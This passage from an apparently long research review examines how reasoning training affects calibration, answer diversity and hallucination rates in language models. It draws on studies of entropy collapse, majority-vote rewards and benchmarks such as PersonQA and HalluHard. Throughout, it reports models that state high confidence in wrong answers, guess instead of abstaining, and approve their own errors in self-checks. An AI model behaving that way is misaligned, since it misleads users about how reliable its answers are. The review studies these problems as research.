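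Greater accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B got 72% right with an ECE of 0.13, while a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 73% right with an ECE of 0.04. On NonambigQA, a harder set, the reasoning version was less accurate (49% against 52%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.20 against 0.30).

The count of 33 may be slightly too high, because the published tables give identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, presumably because of a copying error. In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on those rows, Yoon and colleagues showed the ordinary models three examples of long reasoning and asked them to reason similarly. On NonambigQA, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.13 for the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and from 0.31 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-32B. The experiment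 involved no training, so the improvement must have come from the way the models reasoned.

### Why the studies disagree

The before-and-after studies isolate the effect of a reward, whereas Yoon and colleagues compare finished models. Their ordinary models were a weak baseline for calibration. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the 85% or 95% confidence band. The reasoning version of Qwen in the TriviaQA comparison learned by imitating R1, with no binary reward of its own. Its good calibration is therefore evidence about long reasoning, but provides little evidence about the reward that first produced that reasoning in R1.

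The amount of reasoning differs as well. The binary-reward model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA wrote an average of only 92 tokens per question, which leaves hardly any room to consider alternatives. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. If models become better calibrated by reconsidering their answers, the models in these two experiments had little chance to do so.

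Benchmark difficulty accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. Calibration looked good on the older benchmarks ARC-Challenge and MMLU but poor on GPQA and SimpleQA. For three of the four models, expected calibration error fell almost linearly as accuracy rose, as happens when confidence barely changes between tests. A model that always states 90% confidence looks well calibrated on any test where it gets 90% right.

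The way researchers ask for confidence is probably less important. Yoon and colleagues had models choose from ten named confidence bands, and when a model didn't assess its own reasoning, they inserted a sentence to make it do so. This method could have favoured the reasoning models, but they still did better when the test was repeated with plain percentages and with a similar two-step procedure for the ordinary models.

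It seems likely that long reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, that a binary reward can make it less accurate, and that a finished reasoning model reflects both effects. Mei and colleagues did not compare their models with ordinary versions, so their results show that reasoning models are overconfident, but not that they are more overconfident than ordinary models.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

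Yoon and colleagues also cut each chain of reasoning off at successive tenths of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and some got worse. But when the researchers made reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve. More reasoning may help only while the model still has something to check.

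Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract states only that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. The effect differed between tests. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by about 11 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, where a model either remembers the fact or doesn't, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers, raising ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

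*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets consistently made models more overconfident about statements on climate and health. The models had to judge how confident experts are in each statement, rather than how confident they were in their own answers. Reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgements right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%. This fits the SimpleQA result, since in both cases the models needed information that more reasoning couldn't supply.

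Confidence taken from word probabilities also depends on when researchers measure it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with a binary reward. Before any reasoning, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, down from 0.59 in the starting model, so it tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. This early measure reflects only how predictable the first word of the response was, which can be the result of a standard opening rather than an assessment of the problem. Confidence over the whole chain was much more useful. A vote among the most confident tenth of the chains had 62.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. Restricting the vote in the same way lowered accuracy by about five points in a version fine-tuned on another model's correct solutions.

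### Doubt in the chain, certainty in the answer

In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a model's confidence changed during its reasoning chain, although it would have given the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, at any point. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

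One experiment tested which parts of the reasoning matter for calibration. GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning chains of the R1-trained Qwen model, which then stated its confidence again. On TriviaQA, the original chains gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.11. Removing the backtracking and rejected alternatives raised it to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence raised it only to 0.06. The model seems to base its confidence mainly on how its search for the answer went.

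Without the phrases of doubt in its reasoning chain, the model became more confident overall, but its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. It now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right.

This kind of doubt often disappears before the final answer, as AbstentionBench found with unanswerable questions. A right-or-wrong reward could encourage this. Writing "maybe I've misread this" in the chain can lead the model to check its work and find the right answer, and training then reinforces the doubt along with the rest of the rollout. The same words after the answer can't change the reward. A model could therefore learn to express doubt while reasoning but sound certain in its final answer, although no experiment here isolates that effect.

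Some evidence suggests that a trained model retains information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the binary-reward model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities were still much too high, because the model had usually chosen the answer during its reasoning and was only copying it out.

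### Self-checks that confirm a mistake

Many reasoning chains include a check, and a check that approves a wrong answer can make it more convincing. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such approval false endorsement. The researchers had models reason to a draft answer, judge whether it was reliable, and then give a final answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct approved 33% of its wrong answers on grade-school mathematics problems and 39% of its wrong answers on MATH, a harder set.

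Rewarding the check separately reduced the problem. The model gained a point when it judged the draft correctly and lost one when it judged it incorrectly. With only the reflection part of the method, false endorsements fell to 19% and 22% on the two sets, and accuracy rose slightly. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a plain binary reward, so it can't show whether such a reward makes self-checks more lenient. A binary reward plausibly could, because the check usually confirms the answer in successful rollouts, and training reinforces that confirmation along with the answer.

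A separate check doesn't always do better. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how confident it was in the original answer. With a neutral prompt, confidence tended to rise. When the prompt asked for flaws in the reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. Even where overconfidence fell, asking for flaws may have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which reduces an overconfident model's ECE without making it better at finding its mistakes. On StrategyQA, an easier test, the strictest version of the prompt slightly increased the average ECE.

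## Loss of variety in sampled answers as an uncertainty signal

A user can also look for errors by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The user doesn't need to see the model's internal probabilities or ask it to judge its own work, but the method works only if the model's answers vary when it is uncertain.

### Measuring agreement

In self-consistency, the simplest version of this approach, the user samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. That answer is usually more accurate than a single response, as *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes. The vote also gives a rough measure of confidence, since an answer with nine votes out of ten is probably more reliable than one with four.

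Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers. In free text, "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July" are three different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples in each group, then, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) sets it out,

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

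Suppose ten samples use ten different wordings, but six of them mean A and four mean B. Their entropy is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, if each wording counts as a separate answer. Grouping them by meaning lowers the entropy to 0.67, and it would be 0 if all ten meant A.

Low semantic entropy shows only that the model's answers are consistent. A model that learned a false fact in pretraining will repeat it every time, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns that self-consistency checks fail when a model is overconfident about a fact. Repeated sampling is therefore better at exposing guesses than misconceptions. Right-or-wrong rewards are thought to encourage guessing, so it matters whether they also make guesses harder to detect.

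### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours unanimity

Suppose a model assigns answer A a 0.6 probability of being right and answer B a 0.4 probability, and these probabilities are accurate. Sampling answers in those proportions gives an accuracy of 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always answering A gives 60%.

More generally, if the model says A with frequency s, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,

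which is highest when s = 1. Training therefore favours unanimity, and ten agreeing samples then accompany an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right. On a question where A has a 99% chance, the ten samples also agree. Before training, a user could have told the two questions apart by counting votes. Afterwards the count is ten to nil on both.

A majority vote would have produced the same gain without training. With enough samples from the original model, answer A wins nearly every vote, so the vote is right about 60% of the time. After training, each response in effect gives the answer that would have won the vote. The user gets the higher accuracy from one sample but can no longer see how close the vote was.

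The example assumes that the model can't learn which questions have B as their answer. On a training question, the checker rewards the right answer, so with enough practice the model could memorize it, and unanimous samples on that question would then be justified. On new questions, the model can apply only what it has learned in general. That may include a tendency to always give its most probable answer, which earns more reward in training because that answer is right more often than the alternatives.

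### The measured fall in policy entropy

Most of the evidence on variety concerns policy entropy. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy formula above also applies to these probabilities. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 choice 0.33 and a 99/1 choice 0.06. Policy entropy is the average entropy per token across the model's responses to a set of questions.

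In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. When they did nothing to preserve the models' entropy, it fell steeply at first and then continued towards zero. In runs of 2,400 updates, on average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates.

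The two quantities were so closely linked that a simple curve fitted them:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of training data. With hypothetical values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model would have 37% accuracy at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at an entropy of 0.1. It could never exceed 50%, because entropy can't fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

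The curve suggests that models lose variety as they gain accuracy, as in the example with A and B. But the amount they lose is not fixed. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra term that rewarded entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Entropy then stayed close to that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and surpassed the ordinary run's. This doesn't contradict the curve, which Cui and colleagues claim only for training without such a term. They also acknowledge that other teams have seen different patterns with different models or data.

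The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an argument that rewarding only the final answer forces a model to keep its entropy high while it explores, and that this leads to more hallucination. That argument is hard to reconcile with these runs, in which entropy fell.

### Causes and remedies

Cui and colleagues also derive how much one update changes entropy. For a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every choice, the change is approximately

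−η × Cov(log π, π × A),

where η is the learning rate, π is the probability of a choice, A is its advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the choices a model already favours also earn the most reward, and rises when rare choices do. In their experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

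The covariance was larger on easier problems. Narrowing the answers does little harm there, because the model is usually right and its samples should agree, but it is harmful if it spreads to questions where the model is unreliable. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics also lowered entropy on prompts from other subjects, though by less.

Part of the fall comes from a limit in the training algorithm. GRPO usually stops rewarding a change once an update has moved a token's probability by more than 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, while one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. This restricts increases for unlikely tokens that led to a right answer, but not for tokens that were already likely. *DAPO* reports that with the standard limit, the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Its fix, called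 Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower limit could push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. With this change, entropy stayed higher and the AIME score rose from 36% to 38%.

When Jin and colleagues tried the same change, entropy increased rather than collapsing. Loosening the lower limit instead made the collapse worse, which agrees with the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Entropy also fell faster when they made more updates from each batch of rollouts, and generally ended lower when the training questions were less varied. Keeping entropy up is not a complete solution even for accuracy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher prevents the collapse but not a later stall in performance, and that too much entropy obscures the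 learning signal with noise.

Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act directly on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to those with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
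|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run once that run had levelled off.

Entropy collapse was still a practical problem in 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as it stopped exploring. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggests countering the problem during fine-tuning by raising the probability of unlikely tokens and reducing overconfident peaks.

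These remedies aim to make models more accurate by helping them explore. More variety on every question would not necessarily help users find errors, because correct answers would vary more too. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* comes closer to what users need by adding a reward that makes correct rollouts converge on one meaning and keeps incorrect ones dispersed, so agreement between samples becomes evidence that the answer is correct.

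### Variety of wording, methods and answers

Policy entropy can be a poor guide to whether a model's final answers vary. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the model is certain of every token except the name that answers the question, where it is split 60/40 between two names. The average entropy is 0.67/100, or about 0.007, yet repeated samples give different answers. Another model might always give the same name but choose between two synonyms with 90/10 odds at every token. Its average entropy is 0.33, nearly fifty times as high.

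The methods used to reach an answer can vary separately from both. The table shows some hypothetical combinations.

| Ten samples of one question | Token entropy | Variety of methods | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method and one answer, worded differently each time | high | low | none |
| Several methods that all give one answer | moderate | high | none |
| Fixed wording, with one uncertain name | low | low | high |

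Policy entropy could therefore fall sharply mostly because the wording became more uniform, while the answers stayed as varied as before. It could also stay almost the same while the variety of answers disappeared. Some researchers link entropy and variety more closely. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning*, for example, calls entropy a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) objects that the usual average combines successful responses with failed ones and reasoning with formatting. It also argues that different responses may be rewordings of one strategy. In its tests on a small Qwen model, higher average entropy was not consistently associated with better or worse performance.

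Sampled answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them varies and is poorly supported. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives an example in which most samples answer "New York City" but reach it through very different reasoning, often with unsupported claims. The paper proposes comparing the reasoning as well as the answers. This could recover some information about uncertainty after the final answers have stopped varying, unless training has made the reasoning uniform too.

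Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the variety of final answers falls along with entropy. They recorded average accuracy over 64 attempts and pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts. During training, entropy had a correlation with pass@64 of 0.59 on the AMC 2023 mathematics problems and 0.57 on Minerva, another mathematics set. Its correlations with average accuracy were −0.13 and −0.15, respectively. When entropy was lower, the model tended to solve fewer problems even once in 64 attempts, although its average accuracy was no worse. This would be expected if it was repeating the same answers more often. On the AIME problems, however, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was much weaker.

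### Whether sampling still reveals errors

The most direct test would be to sample ten answers to each question in a new set, from the same model before and after right-or-wrong training, and compare how well agreement among the answers separates right ones from wrong ones. None of the studies discussed here does exactly this, though two come close.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models, but only 0.51 in the tuned ones, barely better than chance. A binary reward can't be the whole cause of this drop, because the tuned models had also been through fine-tuning and, in most cases, preference training.

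Huang and colleagues also measured confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 95%. Across five pairs of models, tuning multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables give different error counts for some of the same models and are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy. When the researchers sampled the tuned models' confident errors ten more times, 68% of them came back as the same false answer. Frequent repetition is expected, though, because these answers were chosen for their high probability. A three-token answer with a 95% probability for each token has an 86% chance of reappearing in any one sample.

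To separate the stages of training, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning, then after preference optimization, and finally after RLVR. In the table, "confident" again means an average token probability of at least 95%, and the first two columns show shares of all questions.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers | Entropy of first token |
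|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

RLVR increased the number of confident errors from 621 to 852, even though it trained the model on mathematics and instruction following, and the test asked about facts such as who directed a film. The earlier training stages had a larger effect, since RLVR accounts for a little under a third of the total increase in confident errors and about an eighth of the fall in first-token entropy. As with Tülu's results on AbstentionBench, heavier reasoning training could have a larger effect. These measurements use token probabilities, so they don't directly show how often repeated samples disagree.

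Jin and colleagues also use token probabilities, but better isolate the effect of the reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to right responses than to wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was narrower. The gap narrowed more when they changed the training to speed up the loss of entropy, and less when they slowed it. Because they deliberately varied entropy within one training setup, their results are fairly good evidence that losing entropy contributes to overconfidence, at least in that model.

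Repeated sampling still works to some extent on finished reasoning models. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check cut errors in four frontier models, and how often o1-preview repeated an answer on SimpleQA roughly matched its accuracy. Both tests used questions about obscure facts, so the models may have kept more variety in their answers than they would in mathematics and code, which dominate RLVR. Developers may also have used methods such as Clip-Higher to preserve variety. The earlier figures from small open models therefore can't show how much of the signal is left in a commercial product.

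Taking more samples may not restore the signal where it has weakened. Huang and colleagues found that self-consistency on Llama-3-8B-Instruct removed only 22 of 324 confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers.

### Training that rewards agreement

Some methods reward agreement among sampled answers, which should remove the signal fastest. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) trains a model on questions without known answers. It samples a group of responses, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that matches it. In the example with A and B, A usually wins the vote and earns the reward, even on the 40% of questions where B is right. A reward based on the true answer would reinforce B on those questions.

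*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses an idealized reward for agreement among a model's sampled answers. It proves that the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses an external tool to check answers so that the reward doesn't depend on popularity alone. After training on agreement, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the training rewarded unanimity on every question.

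Developers still have a reason to use such methods, because they can make models much more accurate. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It works because wrong answers often differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer wins the vote, and training can raise accuracy on that question from 30% to 100%. If one wrong answer gets 35% of the votes instead, training can make the samples just as unanimous while lowering accuracy from 30% to zero.

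The majority answer can also change from right to wrong during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small Llama model's majority answers on AMC problems began to change rapidly early in training, when right answers still won the vote on more than 31% of the problems. It proposes intervening at that point, before right answers lose their majorities.

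Another remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus can prevent collapse if the developer adds it before GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, but not afterwards. The likely reason is that the standard deviation shrinks as the answers converge, so the division magnifies the reward for matching the other answers. It also magnifies a bonus added beforehand, but a bonus added afterwards stays the same size and eventually becomes too small by comparison to have an effect.

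## Hallucination rates in reasoning models released since 2025

Most of the training experiments used small open models, so they can't establish how often finished products hallucinate. The belief that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones comes largely from two sets of results published in 2025, one from OpenAI and one about DeepSeek-R1 from Vectara, a startup that sells AI software to businesses.

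### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, then its newest reasoning models, on 16 April 2025 with a system card, a report on the models' safety tests. OpenAI compared the two models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
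| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI published only the first two columns of figures, as accuracy and hallucination rate. The other two columns rest on the assumption that both rates are shares of all questions. This seems right because the SimpleQA figures for o4-mini are close to those from Kalai and colleagues.

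On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was twice o1's. OpenAI attributed this to o3's tendency to make "more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. On short questions, making more claims means abstaining less. Per hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, about 41% of its extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. o3 has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. o1 stays ahead at any penalty above about 0.7 of a point.

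This explanation describes what changed but not why, and OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Size can explain why o4-mini gave fewer right answers, but it may not fully explain the hallucinations, because a model with less knowledge can also decline to answer more often. The earlier small reasoning model o3-mini hallucinated on only 14.8% of PersonQA questions.

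The comparison with o1 can't show that reasoning training raises hallucination, because o1 is also a reasoning model. OpenAI's non-reasoning models are a better baseline. GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of PersonQA questions and GPT-4.5 on 19%, according to the press article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025). o1 hallucinated less often than both, and o3 only slightly more often than GPT-4o.

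The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wasn't sure that the rise in hallucination rate from o1 to o3 was interesting enough for dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA. Outsiders therefore can't check how obscure the questions are, or whether the prompt told the models they could abstain.

### DeepSeek-R1's summaries

Vectara tested a different skill, summarizing documents. It used its own detection model to check the summaries for statements the documents didn't support. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3.

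R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training than comparing o3 with o1. Human annotators also marked R1's outputs as hallucinated more often than V3's, so the gap doesn't come only from mistakes by the detection model.

However, in Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Xu and Mendelevitch classed 71.7% of R1's hallucinations as benign, meaning the statement was true but not in the source. If a document describes a flood in Lyon and the summary adds that Lyon is in France, the addition is correct but still counts as a hallucination. They call this habit overhelping, and they don't think reasoning is the main cause of R1's higher hallucination rate.

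If the same share applies to the whole test, R1's rate of non-benign hallucinations was about 4%, close to V3's total rate. Some of V3's hallucinations were presumably benign too, so R1 probably made more false statements than V3, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between their total rates of 14.3% and 3.9%.

Other reasoning models did well on the same task. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported that closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest hallucination rates in Vectara's test. The press article on o3 cites a summarization leaderboard on Hugging Face, apparently Vectara's, where o3-mini at high reasoning effort had a rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for GPT-4o.

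### Why the two sets of rates don't combine

GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 30% on PersonQA and 1.5% on summaries, but an average of the two would be meaningless because PersonQA requires a model to recall facts from memory, whereas a summarization test supplies all the information needed. A true fact added from memory can earn credit on PersonQA but counts as a hallucination in a summary. The units also differ, since a short answer contains one fact that could be wrong, while a summary contains several, and a longer summary has more chances to include something unsupported.

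A model summarizing a document doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining, as it does when asked for a birthplace it doesn't know, because it can always write a summary faithful to the text. R1's extra hallucinations in summaries are therefore weak evidence that right-or-wrong rewards taught it to guess, even though its training used such rewards.

### GPT-5 and the effect of search

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did much better on several existing tests. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 models without web browsing had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. They don't find this very reassuring, because such tests tend to use topics that the web covers extensively.

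They also cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. A model can hardly do better, because about 3% of the questions are faulty. Search probably accounts for most of this accuracy, since a search version of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 90%.

An independent ranking also favoured GPT-5. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 Chinese and American models, including 20 general-purpose and 15 reasoning models, for factual errors and departures from the given context in a Chinese-language setting. GPT-5's thinking mode came first and its automatic mode second, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. The result shows that a reasoning model can have comparatively few hallucinations of both kinds, though not that reasoning models do better on average.

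### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions based on each conversation, for a total of three turns.

The instructions require the model to cite sources for its factual claims. In the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge takes five claims from each response, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source can't be found or doesn't support it. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one.

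The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the models that Fan and colleagues ran in more than one mode.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
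| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 points for GPT-5.2. It raised DeepSeek's average by a point because the rate rose in programming, while the rates in the other three subjects fell slightly. Search had a larger effect, lowering the average by 16 points for GPT-5.2 and 30 points for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on research and medical questions.

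These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they are not shares of false statements. Without search, a model has to produce its citations from memory. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a bad reference for 28% of its claims, and for 74% the cited source didn't support the content. Search cut the first figure to 6% but the second only to 52%. Fan and colleagues note that models often can't open the PDFs their searches find. The judge matched human decisions about content 88% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

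HalluHard measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of reasoning training. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off is still a model that OpenAI trained to reason, and if it had learned to guess during that training, it would probably guess in both modes. The results are good evidence that thinking longer doesn't generally make a model hallucinate more, but they don't show how the training reward affected hallucination.

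More reasoning effort didn't steadily reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed within two points of 45% at every level. Both models cited more sources as effort rose, with GPT-5.2 going from 647 distinct references with no reasoning to 920 at high effort. Fan and colleagues see a risk in these longer answers, since each added claim can be wrong. This resembles OpenAI's explanation for o3, except that GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims fell. HalluHard checks only five claims per response, so the longer answers could still contain as many false claims in total.

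In the subjects where models cite sources, errors also built up over a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones. In programming, the error rate fell instead as the questions became narrower. A test with one question per conversation, such as PersonQA, can't detect either effect.

Fan and colleagues separately tested abstention with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little-known and others invented for the test. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items but make up answers about the real ones. One possible reason, which Fan and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues, is that a guess about a real item has some chance of being right. Another is that the training data contain enough about a real item for the model to recognise its name but not to recall the details.

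Reasoning affected abstention differently in different companies' models. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. AbstentionBench had also found less abstention in the reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen, which were both trained on R1's outputs. GPT-5.2's result shows that reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce abstention.

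### Scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the test that deducts a point for each wrong answer and does not let models use search, covers more releases. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four out of 40 models had a positive score. Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously the most accurate model.

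By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode.

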